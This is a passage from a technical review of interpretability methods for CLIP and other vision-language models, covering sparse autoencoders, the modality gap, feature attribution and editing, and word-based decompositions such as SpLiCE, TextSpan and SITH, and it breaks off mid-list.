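The gap almost disappeared in every model. On LAION, CLIP lost 12 percentage points of recall, though the paper's claim that performance was not harmed is roughly true for the other models. On COCO, recall fell for all six models, by an average of five points. Accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs from class names stayed about the same. CLIP's loss of recall means that its single-modality atoms carried some of the information that matches images with captions.

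The "before" figures already include the SAE's reconstruction error, which is often larger than the effect of removing atoms. With its original embeddings, CLIP had a recall of 0.97 on LAION and classified 60% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Reconstruction lowered recall to 0.88 and accuracy to 35%.

A much simpler method is to subtract the average image embedding from every image embedding and the average text embedding from every caption embedding. On LAION, this closed the gap between the averages and raised recall by one point on average. But the image and text embeddings still had differently shaped distributions, and removing atoms brought those shapes closer together. Subtracting the LAION averages also left a larger gap on COCO.

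Many of the strongest single-modality features were variations on one offset. Their atoms had cosine similarities above 0.9 to each other, no two were ever active on the same input, and as a group they were active on about half of all inputs, as a single feature for "image" or "text" would be. Weaker single-modality features captured details that usually occur in only one modality, such as badly cropped pictures or the phrasing of news headlines.

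Removing single-modality atoms also helps when someone edits an image search with words, for example by adding "is not red but blue" to the embedding of a red shoe. With ordinary addition, a classifier could tell the edited SigLIP 2 embeddings from those of real images 99% of the time. When Dhimoïla and colleagues added only the text's shared atoms, the classifier's accuracy fell to 61%, where 50% would be chance. Search scores rose only slightly, from 0.787 to 0.798 for SigLIP 2 and from 0.681 to 0.683 for CLIP.

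### Do single-modality features come from the model or the SAE?

The gap itself belongs to the model, since anyone can measure it without an SAE. But it doesn't follow that the model represents "rabbit" separately for images and text. The four embeddings in the example fit two dictionaries exactly:

| Dictionary | Atoms | Non-zero weights per embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | "rabbit", "car", "image", "text" | 2 |
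| Separate | rabbit photo, car photo, rabbit caption, car caption | 1 |

Both dictionaries have four atoms and no error, but the second gives sparser codes, so an ordinary SAE would tend to learn it. This resembles absorption, where the "mammal" atom included part of "animal" because the code then needed one fewer weight. With many concepts, however, the separate dictionary needs nearly twice as many atoms.

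Dhimoïla and colleagues tested the ambiguity on synthetic embeddings with known atoms. When the true dictionary had shared atoms, the ordinary SAE reconstructed the data almost perfectly but found the wrong features. Its feature weights had an average similarity of 0.29 to the true ones, compared with 0.52 for the aligned SAE. When images and text had separate atoms, the two SAEs did about equally well (0.83 and 0.81), so the extra term didn't invent shared features. But 0.52 is far from full recovery, and real embeddings may break the assumption in ways the synthetic data don't.

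Results on the same CLIP embeddings also depended on the type of SAE. With eight atoms per coordinate and 20 non-zero weights, the Bridge ratio was 0.33 for the ordinary MP-SAE, 0.97 for BatchTopK and 1.98 for TopK. With 64 atoms per coordinate and 50 non-zero weights, an ordinary BatchTopK SAE reached 2.71, about the same as the aligned SAE's 2.69. An SAE can therefore learn many shared features without the extra term. The second test used both more atoms and more non-zero weights, so it is unclear which raised BatchTopK's ratio.

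Papadimitriou and colleagues also varied the training data, from five images per caption to five captions per image. The number of features for each modality shifted with the mix, but the most heavily used features stayed much the same.

The strong "image" and "text" offsets therefore probably come from the model, while the split of an ordinary concept into two features depends at least partly on the SAE. One could test this further by subtracting each modality's average embedding before training an ordinary SAE. If the SAE still learned two features for "rabbit", the constant offset could not be the cause of the split.

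### Training CLIP itself to be sparse

*Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) trains CLIP so that its own embeddings are sparse, instead of fitting an SAE to a finished model. The final layer gains a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and the embedding grows from 768 numbers to 55,296 (72 times as many). Training still uses CLIP's ordinary loss on images and captions, with no decoder and no reconstruction error. Each coordinate acts as a feature that images and captions share from the start.

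In small trials, the ReLU lowered accuracy unless the embedding was also made larger. An L1 penalty or a TopK limit worked less well for enforcing sparsity, probably because both reduced the number of active features too early in training. Qin and colleagues controlled sparsity by capping the factor by which CLIP multiplies similarities before computing its loss. A lower cap gave sparser embeddings, though the researchers can't fully explain why.

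They then trained full-sized models on 2.2 billion image-text pairs, with one dense model for comparison. "Sparse+" has the lower cap:

| Test | Dense | Sparse | Sparse+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of coordinates that are non-zero | 100% | 0.66% | 0.47% |
| Classification, average of six general tests | 75.1% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| ImageNet alone | 78.0% | 77.1% | 77.0% |
| Finding the right COCO image for a caption | 45.5% | 43.7% | 41.8% |
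| Finding the right COCO caption for an image | 62.7% | 59.9% | 57.0% |

Classification was about as accurate as with dense embeddings, but retrieval was worse, especially for the sparser model. Qin and colleagues suspect that the sparse embeddings mostly represent the main subject of a picture, whereas COCO captions often mention several things. The larger final layer gives the image encoder 14% more parameters, so the small gains in classification may come from model size rather than sparsity.

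Clarity measures interpretability as the average similarity between the images that activate a feature. It is close to the monosemanticity score but does not account for the size of the weights. On ImageNet, Clarity was 0.559 for Sparse+, 0.519 and 0.521 for two published SAEs, and 0.485 for the dataset as a whole. The advantage over the SAEs is small on this scale, and some of it may come from sparser codes, since Sparse+ had 344 active features per image and the SAEs had more than 900. The comparison also lacked an untrained control, the kind of control that had exposed a weakness of the monosemanticity score.

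The difference in modality was much clearer. Most features in Sparse+ were active for both images and text by Papadimitriou and colleagues' modality score, even after only 1% of training. Qin and colleagues could therefore name a feature by finding the words that activated it most. The top images for one feature showed British money, buildings and food, and its top words were mostly names of British cities. Some features changed completely during training, including one that responded first to goatees, then to Ryan Gosling, and finally to David Beckham.

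Sparse CLIP shows that a model can match images with text mostly through shared features. This may not be true of ordinary CLIP, which is a different model with a different final layer.

### Neighbourhoods instead of directions

In *Through the LENS*, Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that the same atoms apply everywhere in the space. They also study a different kind of model. LENS describes the vectors inside the language models of two chatbots, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, which process image patches and pieces of text (tokens) together.

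LENS divides these vectors into 8,192 neighbourhoods and describes a vector x in neighbourhood k as

x ≈ μₖ + Wₖz

where μₖ is the centre of the neighbourhood, Wₖ contains ten directions along which its members vary, and z gives the position of x along them. Each neighbourhood has its own ten directions. This suits data that fill many dimensions overall but only a few in any one place. For each vector, LENS also computes the probability that it belongs to each neighbourhood.

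Kachko and colleagues call a neighbourhood mixed if image patches and text tokens each make up less than 80% of its members. In LLaVA, the number of mixed neighbourhoods rose from 0 at layer 8 to 55 at layer 16 and 472 at layer 29. In Qwen3-VL, it fell from 464 at layer 9 to 61 at layer 18, then rose to 128 at layer 27. This fits the designs of the two models, since LLaVA receives image information only at its input, while Qwen3-VL adds more in several early layers. One mixed neighbourhood in Qwen3-VL contained pictures of polar bears and text about them.

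Even at the highest count, about 94% of neighbourhoods belonged mainly to one modality, so SAEs are not the only method that separates images from text. But LENS groups vectors by position, so a large offset between images and text tends to put them in different neighbourhoods even if their content is the same. This is like the separate dictionary in the example, which used one atom per embedding.

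Kachko and colleagues tested whether matching content can still be found across modalities, using a photograph, a picture of the written class name, and the name as text for each of 1,000 ImageNet classes. At layer 27 of Qwen3-VL, the original vectors correctly matched photographs with pictures of the names 14.9% of the time, compared with 48.6% for vectors built from LENS's probabilities and positions. At layer 29 of LLaVA, accuracy in matching photographs with text rose from 27.1% to 34.7%. They didn't compare LENS with subtracting the average of each modality, which had improved retrieval for most of the models Dhimoïla and colleagues tested.

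They also moved vectors towards the centre of a neighbourhood while the chatbot was writing and checked whether its text turned to the matching concept. People rated 80 outputs for relevance and fluency on a scale from 0 to 2. The median was 1.64 for LENS, 1.43 for simply asking the chatbot to write about the concept, and 0.31 for an SAE designed for images and text. The centres therefore affect what the chatbots write. But a language model labelled the neighbourhoods, and people rated only the chatbots' text, so the ratings don't show how well the labels describe the neighbourhoods' members.

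## Do learned features account for a model's predictions?

A "grass" feature can be active on most photographs of rabbits without affecting whether a classifier labels them "rabbit". Three claims about a feature therefore need separate evidence. The first is that the feature is present, meaning that it is active on certain images. The second is that it contributes to a score, meaning that part of the number a classifier computes for "rabbit" comes from the feature's weight. The third and strongest is that changing the weight changes the output.

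*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a feature in an SAE for CLIP that was active on photographs of car accidents, on crashed planes and on cartoons of collisions. In DINOv2, the researchers found only features for particular visual details, such as crumpled metal. The CLIP feature shows that CLIP's embeddings carry information about accidents, but a classifier built on CLIP may not use it. Not finding a similar feature in DINOv2 is weaker evidence that DINOv2 lacks the concept, because the SAE may have split it into several features.

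### Splitting a score into contributions

*Into the Rabbit Hull* split a linear probe's score into one contribution per atom, zᵢ(Dᵢ · w). The last layer of many classifiers allows the same split, with w as the vector for one class. That split was approximate, and an exact one also needs the residual r and the SAE's fixed vector b:

h = Σᵢ zᵢDᵢ + b + r

Taking the dot product of both sides with w gives

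h · w = Σᵢ zᵢ(Dᵢ · w) + b · w + r · w

The term b · w is the same for every image, as is any constant that the classifier adds. The last term, r · w, is the part of the score that the features don't explain.

Suppose embeddings have four coordinates, b is zero, and the three atoms point along the first three axes. A photograph has the embedding (2, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5), so the SAE misses the fourth coordinate. The class vectors are (1.2, 0.4, −0.6, 1) for "rabbit" and (1, 0.4, 0.6, −0.2) for "hare":

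| Part of the embedding | Weight | Contribution to "rabbit" | Contribution to "hare" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "long ear" | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| "grass" | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| "snow" | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| residual | – | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| total | – | 3.2 | 2.8 |

The classifier predicts "rabbit", but the three features alone give a higher score to "hare" (2.9) than to "rabbit" (2.7). The residual changes the prediction to "rabbit", although it has only 4% of the embedding's squared length. "Grass" adds 0.6 to both scores, so it does not affect the choice between them. An explanation of why the classifier chose one class over another should use the difference between the two class vectors in place of w.

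How much the residual matters depends on the SAE. Qin and colleagues tested CLIP with reconstructions from a published SAE that had more than 900 active features per image. Accuracy fell from 68.8% to 67.5% on ImageNet and from 73.3% to 69.5% on a flower dataset. Accuracy fell much further in tests by Dhimoïla and colleagues, whose codes had only 20 non-zero weights. The models and SAEs also differ, so code length may not be the only cause, but codes short enough to read can leave out much of the information needed for classification.

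Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of faithfulness, which is how closely predictions from the reconstructed embedding match those from the original. If reconstruction corrects ten mistakes and causes ten new ones, accuracy stays the same even though twenty predictions have changed.

### Importance before the last layer

The formula is exact only if everything after the embedding is linear. An embedding from an earlier layer still passes through attention and other nonlinear steps, where the effect of one feature depends on the others. Even CLIP's output has a mild version of this problem, because CLIP divides the embedding by its length before comparing it with text. Removing one feature changes the length, which rescales every other contribution.

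In their 2023 comparison of concept-extraction methods, Fel and colleagues proposed estimating importance with the methods that produce heat maps, applied to the weights in a code instead of the pixels in an image. Three of these methods work as follows:

- Occlusion sets one weight to zero and records how far the score falls.
- Gradient × input multiplies a weight by the rate at which the score changes with it.
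- Integrated gradients averages that rate while all the weights grow together from zero to their actual values, and then multiplies the average by the weight.

For a linear last layer, the rate of change is always Dᵢ · w, so all three methods give the contribution zᵢ(Dᵢ · w). Fel and colleagues report that these methods, along with one based on random masks, reach the best possible scores on three standard faithfulness tests at the penultimate layer. One test deletes features from most to least important, and a good ranking makes the model's score fall quickly.

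At earlier layers, the methods can disagree. Suppose "ears" and "whiskers" both have a weight of 1, and later layers compute a score equal to the sum of the two weights, capped at 1. Removing either feature leaves the score at 1, so occlusion gives both an importance of 0. Gradient × input does the same, since small changes from a sum of 2 don't affect the score. But removing both features lowers the score to 0. Integrated gradients gives each an importance of 0.5, because the score rises during the first half of the path from zero weights to the actual ones.

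Averaging a feature's importance over a class can hide differences between images. The handle of an espresso cup, for example, might look unimportant on average even if it decides the prediction for some photographs. Fel and colleagues therefore computed importance for each image and grouped the images with similar results. For "espresso", the groups included images distinguished by foam on the coffee, latte art, transparent cups and the cup's handle.

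An importance score for one layer also doesn't explain how earlier layers produced the feature. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* addresses this by replacing a Vision Transformer's computations with SAE features across all its layers. Any such explanation describes only one dictionary, and when Li compared training runs, many features from one run had no counterpart with the same effect in another.

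### Editing a feature

A direct test of the causal claim changes a feature's weight and runs the rest of the model. The procedure in *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* is:

1. Encode the embedding and decode it again.
2. Subtract the reconstruction from the embedding to get the residual.
3. Change the weight of one feature.
4. Decode the edited code.
5. Add the residual back.

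The edited embedding is h + (z′ᵢ − zᵢ)Dᵢ, where z′ᵢ is the new weight. Adding the residual back keeps reconstruction error from affecting the result, but the residual may still contain some of the feature. In the earlier shrinkage example, an L1 penalty reduced a weight from 2 to 1.8, so setting that weight to zero would leave 0.2 of the atom in the embedding.

The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 atoms on CLIP's layer 11 and a linear classifier for 200 bird species, which was right 79.9% of the time. They then suppressed features that they had interpreted from example images:

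| Bird in the photograph | Suppressed feature | New prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Blue jay | blue feathers | Clark's nutcracker |
| Tropical kingbird | yellow feathers | gray kingbird |
| Canada warbler | black necklace on the chest | Wilson's warbler |
| Purple finch | red feathers | field sparrow |

In each case the newly predicted species looks similar to the original but lacks the suppressed trait, as expected if the interpretations were right. But a similar species is also likely to be the classifier's second choice before the edit, in which case any disturbance that lowers the top score enough would produce it. Moving the embedding the same distance in random directions would show how often this happens, but the paper doesn't report that comparison. Its examples are hand-picked, and it gives no success rate.

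For DINOv2, the researchers trained a linear classifier to label each patch, then set features to zero in every patch of a picture. Without the "sand" feature, the classifier labeled the sandy patches "earth, ground" or "water", while its labels for the other patches hardly changed. The paper takes this as a sign that the features are functionally independent. The evidence is weak, because setting a feature to zero can affect a patch where it was already inactive only indirectly, through attention.

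### How many CLIP features can steer the output?

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) quantified how a feature affects CLIP's predictions instead of relying on hand-picked examples. They used CLIP to compare each image with 5,000 words, which gives a probability for each word. They then set one feature to a fixed high weight on all patches of the image and measured how these probabilities changed.

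The steerability score adds up the squared changes and averages them over images. If the edit moves nearly all the probability to one word, the score is close to 1. If it spreads the probability evenly over four words, the score is about 4 × (1/4)² = 0.25. The cut-off for a steerable feature was 0.1, which corresponds to an even spread over ten words. In a sample of 12,000 features from the last layer, 1,322 (11%) passed, and about 100, including a "dragon" feature, moved all the probability to one word. An "apache" feature spread the probability over words related to helicopters, such as "aircraft" and "rescue".

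The score does not depend on what the words mean, so a feature that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally gets the same score as one that promotes two words for trees. Joseph and colleagues also suggest that a feature with a low score may not affect the output, may affect it only in combination with other features, or may represent something the vocabulary has no word for.

In a test of a quarter of the SAE's features and a quarter of the layer's neurons, the features gave access to about 550 of the 5,000 words and single neurons to about 50. But the SAE had 64 times as many features as the layer had neurons, so the neurons reached more words per unit tested. The share of steerable units was similar. The SAE's advantage is that it can reach more concepts in total.

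Joseph and colleagues used a weight of 150, and larger weights changed nothing further. An atom weighted this heavily probably outweighs the rest of the embedding. In the last layer, the score may then mostly reflect which words lie closest to the atom, regardless of the picture. Steerability measures how someone could control CLIP, but an atom that steers CLIP at a weight of 150 may have little effect at the weights it has on real photographs.

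### Suppressing what should not matter

Joseph and colleagues also set features to zero to make CLIP ignore misleading cues. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, hair colour can mislead a gender classifier. In Waterbirds, a collection of images of birds pasted onto other backgrounds, a land background can mislead a waterbird classifier. For each cue, they selected the features whose average weights were clearly higher on images with the cue than on those without it.

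They measured accuracy on the group of images where CLIP did worst. The strict version chose features that improved both this accuracy and overall accuracy on separate validation images. The relaxed version allowed accuracy to fall by up to 4% in other groups. The table gives the best result over all layers and SAEs, in percent:

| Test | Unedited | SAE features | Neurons | Random SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
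| CelebA, strict | 77.8 | 81.1 | 78.9 | 77.8 |
| CelebA, relaxed | 77.8 | 86.7 | 80.6 | 78.9 |
| Waterbirds, strict | 22.4 | 24.6 | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| Waterbirds, relaxed | 22.4 | 36.6 | 22.4 | 22.6 |

Suppressing the selected SAE features helped more than suppressing neurons or random features, but the gains in the strict version were small. The CelebA scores move in steps of 0.56 points, which suggests a group of 180 images, so the rise from 77.8% to 81.1% would be six images. On Waterbirds, CLIP was wrong on most of the group even in the relaxed version. The random control is also easy to beat, because only about 1% of features are active on a given patch and removing an inactive feature changes nothing. Random features that are active as often as the selected ones would make a stronger control.

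The effect was larger for typographic attacks, in which someone writes a misleading word such as "tiger" on a picture. To find features for written text, Joseph and colleagues compared ImageNet photographs with and without added words. They then added features whose atoms pointed in similar directions, for a total of 495 of the 49,152 features. Suppressing these raised accuracy on three collections of attacked images from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%. It lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs by 0.7 points.

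Defense-Prefix, an existing method that adds a trained token before each class name, reached 73%, 66% and 83% on the same collections. The two methods together reached 73%, 67% and 88%. This is good evidence that the 495 features as a group affect CLIP's predictions. It doesn't show that each one represents text, since some were selected only for the direction of their atoms.

### Does adapting CLIP create new features?

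Features can also help explain how a model changes. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) studies a way of adapting CLIP to new classification tasks by adding a few trainable vectors to the inputs of the image and text encoders, while leaving CLIP's weights unchanged. Accuracy could improve because CLIP's image embeddings gain new features, or because existing features become linked to different classes.

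A feature's contribution is its weight in the image's code multiplied by the dot product of its atom with the text embedding, so adapting the text embedding can change the contribution without changing the code. Suppose a "spots" feature has a weight of 1.5 in a photograph's code, and the dot product of its atom with the text embedding for "leopard" is 0.2. Its contribution is 0.3. If adaptation raises the dot product to 0.6, the contribution rises to 0.9.

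Lim and colleagues trained PatchSAE, a ReLU SAE with 49,152 atoms, on patch and class-token embeddings from layer 11 of the original CLIP. They compared its features before and after adaptation. The weights changed only slightly, and they attribute most of the improvement to new links between existing features and the task's classes.

This conclusion is plausible, but the test is biased towards it. A dictionary fitted to the original CLIP can describe adapted embeddings only in terms of the original features, so anything new would tend to end up in the residual. It would be fairer to check whether the residual grows after adaptation, or to train a second SAE on the adapted model. The result may not apply to full fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights and has more scope to create features.

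### Ten features for medical scans

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) tested how well a few features can replace a whole embedding. They trained nested (Matryoshka) SAEs on embeddings of 909,873 CT and MRI images from DINOv3 and from BiomedParse, a model for medical images. They used scans from three institutions only for testing.

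Classifiers using the full embeddings recognised anatomy with an AUC of 0.907 for BiomedParse and 0.912 for DINOv3. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random image with a given property above a random image without it, so chance is 0.5. With only the top ten SAE features, the classifiers recovered 87.8% of this performance for BiomedParse and 82.4% for DINOv3.

These percentages appear to be simple ratios of AUCs, so random guessing, with an AUC of 0.5, would already recover about 55%. The ten features correspond to AUCs of about 0.80 and 0.75, which is 73% and 61% of the improvement over chance. Wesp and colleagues also trained SAEs on a version of BiomedParse with random weights, and these reached AUCs of 0.61 to 0.65, or 67% to 72% of the trained model's score by the same ratio. Training therefore matters, but less than the headline figure suggests. The random network's embeddings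 were also often easy to reconstruct, with R² up to 0.915, so a high R² is not evidence that the features are useful.

Many of the features could be named. For each model, a language model wrote descriptions of the 100 features with the highest interpretability scores. A second copy of the language model, given a feature's images, picked the right description out of five for 83 of the DINOv3 features and 70 of the BiomedParse features. No clinicians checked the descriptions. The scans excluded disease, so the results concern recognising normal anatomy, not diagnosis.

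The test trains a new classifier, which can use any information that correlates with the answer, so even a perfect score with ten features wouldn't prove that the original model's predictions depend on them. If most rabbit photographs show grass, a new classifier could identify rabbits fairly well from the "grass" feature alone. But the original classifier's "rabbit" vector might be perpendicular to the "grass" atom, in which case the feature contributes nothing to the original "rabbit" score.

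A better test gives the original classifier, unchanged, embeddings rebuilt from the ten features. If its predictions stay the same, the ten features are sufficient for that classifier. Removing them from the full embedding tests whether they are also necessary, although redundant features can hide the effect, as with the ears and whiskers. For a model like DINOv3, which doesn't predict classes itself, the question makes sense only for a particular classifier trained on its embeddings.

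### Side effects of edits

Editing a feature can change more than the feature's label suggests. In the study with the bird examples, suppressing a "car" feature in a street scene also removed "van" from the predicted labels. The feature may represent vehicles in general, which would make the label "car" too narrow.

Overlapping atoms could also be responsible. If the atoms for "car" and "van" have a cosine similarity of 0.6, lowering the "car" weight by 2 moves the embedding by −1.2 along the "van" atom. The output of a classifier that relies on the "van" direction would change, even though the "van" weight in the code stays the same. Re-encoding the edited embedding would show which other features have changed.

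Edits can also produce embeddings unlike any that come from a real image. A blue jay's embedding without "blue feathers" may still contain the crest and every other trait, a combination that may never have occurred in training. Later layers can respond to it in ways that show little about how they process ordinary photographs. Setting a feature to 150 makes this more likely, and Joseph and colleagues suggest it as one reason some features had no clear effect.

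Fel and colleagues measured this risk for reconstructions by computing their distance from the nearest real embeddings. On all three networks they tested, PCA's reconstructions were further from the data than those of k-means or NMF. PCA can also produce negative values at a layer whose real outputs are never negative. The same distance could show whether an edited embedding is still realistic. Researchers could also limit edits to weights the feature has on real images, for example by copying the weight from a photograph of a similar bird without blue feathers.

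Klotz and colleagues edited the photograph, which avoids arbitrary embeddings because the vision model computes the new embedding. But removing a ball from a picture changes many features at once, so a changed prediction can't be attributed to any one of them.

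## How does decomposition into words work?

The atoms of a word dictionary are fixed in advance, so a method only has to find the codes. Because CLIP-type models place images and text in one space, researchers can decompose either kind of embedding into words. The code of an image embedding describes what CLIP represents about one picture, so a large weight on "grass" suggests that CLIP detected grass in it. The code of a text embedding can describe a classifier, because CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing its embedding with those of prompts such as "a photo of a rabbit". Each prompt's embedding acts like the class vector w in the last layer of an ordinary classifier. A large weight on "grass" in the "rabbit" prompt's code therefore suggests that grass raises the "rabbit" score of any photograph.

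### Writing an image as a sum of words

*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method that later ones build on or compete with. Its vocabulary comes from the most frequent words and two-word phrases in the captions of LAION-400M, a collection of web images. The researchers removed entries until no two had a cosine similarity above 0.9, and also dropped phrases that were that similar to the average of their two words. This left 10,000 single words and 5,000 phrases such as "birthday party".

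The modality gap makes it impossible to rebuild image embeddings directly from word embeddings. In the earlier example, every photograph had a positive third coordinate and every caption a negative one, so no sum of caption embeddings with non-negative weights can equal a photograph's embedding. SpLiCE therefore subtracts the average image embedding, estimated on COCO, from each image embedding, and the average word embedding from each word embedding. It then rescales the results to length one.

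For a centred image embedding h and a dictionary D with one word per row, SpLiCE solves

minimise ‖h − zD‖² + 2λ Σᵢ zᵢ over all codes z without negative entries

SpLiCE uses the same L1 penalty as a ReLU SAE, but D is fixed and there is no encoder. It solves the problem separately for each image and needs no training. Values of λ around 0.2 to 0.3 usually give 5 to 20 words per image. To rebuild the embedding, SpLiCE rescales zD to length one, adds the average image embedding and rescales again. The first rescaling of h discards its length, so the result can differ slightly from the original even if the code fits perfectly.

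Bhalla and colleagues ruled out negative weights because "minus tiger" means little to a person. When they allowed negative weights in a test, reconstruction improved slightly, but the codes matched human captions less well because they included words for things that weren't in the picture.

*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) contrasts SpLiCE with DN-CBM, which learns its dictionary from data. DN-CBM trains an SAE and then names each feature with the closest word in a vocabulary, so a name may fit its feature poorly, which can't happen in SpLiCE.

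### An example with two near-synonyms

Suppose that after centring, "rabbit" is (1, 0) and "bunny" is (0.8, 0.6). Their cosine similarity is 0.8, low enough for both to stay in the vocabulary. With λ = 0.2, two photographs of rabbits get these codes:

| Photograph | Embedding | Weight of "rabbit" | Weight of "bunny" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| B | (0.936, 0.352) | 0.36 | 0.48 |
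| A, with "bunny" removed from the vocabulary | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.76 | – |

The two embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.997, but "rabbit" has the higher weight in A and "bunny" in B. Removing "bunny" from the vocabulary raises the weight of "rabbit" in A from 0.48 to 0.76. A word's weight therefore depends on which other words are in the vocabulary, so it doesn't measure how much of that concept the picture contains.

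The split barely affects the reconstruction. For A, the weighted sum is (0.76, 0.21), which is too short because of the penalty, but its cosine similarity with the original is above 0.999. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the choice between similar words is meaningful. If two words had identical embeddings, every way of dividing the weight between them would be equally good.

One remedy is to treat related words as a group. Bhalla and colleagues combined "swimwear", "bra", "trunks" and "underwear" when they analysed CIFAR100, a collection of small labelled photographs. These words had much higher weights in the class "woman" than in the class "man". They looked through the 600 pictures in the class "woman" and found that at least 70 showed women in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed.

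Removing a concept also means removing a group of words, because deleting only "rabbit" from A's code would leave "bunny" in place. In a test on celebrity portraits, Bhalla and colleagues set the weights for glasses and eyewear to zero. CLIP's accuracy on the rebuilt embeddings fell from 88% to 69% for detecting glasses, but only from 97% to 96% for classifying gender. The edit was specific, but the remaining words may still have carried some information about glasses.

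### The original scores and the missing words

SpLiCE's published scores come from a 2024 test of an older OpenCLIP model. With 20 to 35 words per image, classification accuracy stayed at 96% on STL10 but fell from 67% to 66% on SUN397, from 90% to 86% on Caltech101, and from 92% to 83% on VOC 2007. These datasets mostly contain everyday objects and scenes, and a later comparison on ImageNet showed much larger losses.

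Reconstructions from the word dictionary were often no closer to the original embeddings than reconstructions from 15,000 random directions. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that CLIP also encodes "non-semantic" content that words don't capture. But some of the missing content could be recognisable and have no short name. The word dictionary preserved classification much better than the random one. This is some evidence for the words, but the test favours them because the classifier compares images with text embeddings, and the reconstructions are also built from text embeddings.

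SpLiCE also assumes that CLIP's embedding of a picture with two things in it is roughly the sum of their separate embeddings. To test this, Bhalla and colleagues placed two pictures in opposite corners of a blank image and found the weighted sum of the pictures' embeddings that came closest to the embedding of the combined image. The weights were between 0.42 and 0.48, close to a plain average. Even in this simple case, the assumption held only roughly. The cosine similarity between the weighted sum and the combined image's embedding was about 0.76, so the sum missed around 42% of that embedding's squared length.

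Some ImageNet classes, such as red-breasted merganser and American Staffordshire terrier, can't be named with two common words, which shows the limits of the vocabulary. Other words can sometimes make up for a missing name. SpLiCE described curly-coated retrievers as "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog", which summarizes their appearance fairly well. Adding the class names to the dictionary raised accuracy considerably, but a code that contains "American Staffordshire terrier" repeats the classification instead of explaining it.

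Other unexpected words could come from the pictures, from CLIP or from a gap in the vocabulary. "Lilac flowers" had a high weight for monarch butterflies, and nearly half of the butterfly photographs contained purple flowers. "Doll" was one of the seven strongest words for kimonos, although every photograph showed a real person. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to a bias in CLIP or its training captions. "Doll" may also have been the nearest available word for a certain style of dress and make-up, and the code alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

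In a user study, people rated six-word explanations for twenty ImageNet pictures. They found SpLiCE's words more informative and more relevant to the pictures than those of two earlier methods. These ratings show that the words suit the pictures, but they do not show that CLIP relies on the concepts the words name.

### Describing attention heads in words

CLIP's image embedding is a sum. Each attention head and each feed-forward network adds a vector to the class token, and a final matrix maps the total into the space shared with text. Applying the same matrix to a single head's vector allows that vector to be compared with text too.

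Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used this to describe whole heads. Their algorithm, TextSpan, starts from a long list of image descriptions and works as follows:

1. Run many images through CLIP and record what one head adds for each of them.
2. Pick the description whose text embedding accounts for the most variation among these vectors.
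3. Remove that direction from the vectors and from the remaining descriptions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are enough descriptions.

Step 3 makes near-synonyms unlikely to fill the list, because once TextSpan has picked "rabbit", little of "bunny" is left to explain further variation. The output summarizes how a head's contribution varies across a dataset rather than encoding any particular image.

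For one head, most of TextSpan's descriptions were about the number of people or things, such as a pair of subjects, a trio of friends or seven people. For another, they included a preschool teacher, Samoa, the letter K and urban nostalgia. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) automated the search for common themes by showing ChatGPT five hand-labelled heads and asking it to label the others. A language model can also label a list with no clear theme, like the second one, so a label isn't proof of a theme. TextSpan also measures only what a head adds directly to the output, not its influence on later layers.

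### Reading concepts from the weights

TextSpan's descriptions depend on the images used to collect the vectors. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) introduces SITH, which avoids this dependence by analysing CLIP's weights without any images.

An attention head's weights select the patches, and its value-output matrix M determines what it passes on from them. Singular value decomposition splits M into simple parts, so that for a patch vector x

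xM = Σᵢ σᵢ (x · uᵢ) vᵢ

Each uᵢ is a direction the head reads, vᵢ is the direction it writes in response, and σᵢ is the strength of the link between them. If x has a dot product of 2 with u₁ and σ₁ is 3, the head writes 6v₁. For example, a head might read redness from the image patches that show an apple and write it to the class token.

Gentile and colleagues studied the last four layers of a large OpenCLIP model. Each layer has 16 heads and each head has 64 such pairs of directions, which makes 4,096 pairs across the four layers. They mapped the written directions into the space shared with text and expressed each one as a non-negative sum of phrases (five, for example). Choosing only the most similar phrases can fail, because a direction for red apples might get "apple" or "red" but not both. A matching-pursuit search solves this by choosing phrases that fit what the previous ones left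 unexplained. But that search can choose unrelated phrases, so their algorithm, COMP, gives a bonus to phrases that resemble those already chosen.

For the strongest direction of one head, the phrases included "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds". For another, they included "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". These lists are easy to read partly because of the bonus. If a direction combined redness and winter, COMP could fill the list with phrases about red and leave out winter. To judge whether a direction has one meaning, we would need to know how well the phrases reconstruct it, or which phrases a search without the bonus would choose.

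SITH shows what a head can write, but not how often it does so, because that depends on the images and the attention weights, which the method leaves out. Edits provide a partial check. Gentile and colleagues report that strengthening or weakening individual directions reduced CLIP's sensitivity to misleading cues and improved classification on some tasks without retraining.

### Preserving similarities instead of vectors

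Centring gives the image and text embeddings the same mean, but their distributions still have different shapes. In *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) argue that a sum of word embeddings therefore can't fully rebuild an image embedding. Their method, GRACE, is designed to preserve the relations between images instead. If the embeddings of two photographs have a cosine similarity of 0.7, the rebuilt embeddings should too.

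GRACE computes a code in four steps:

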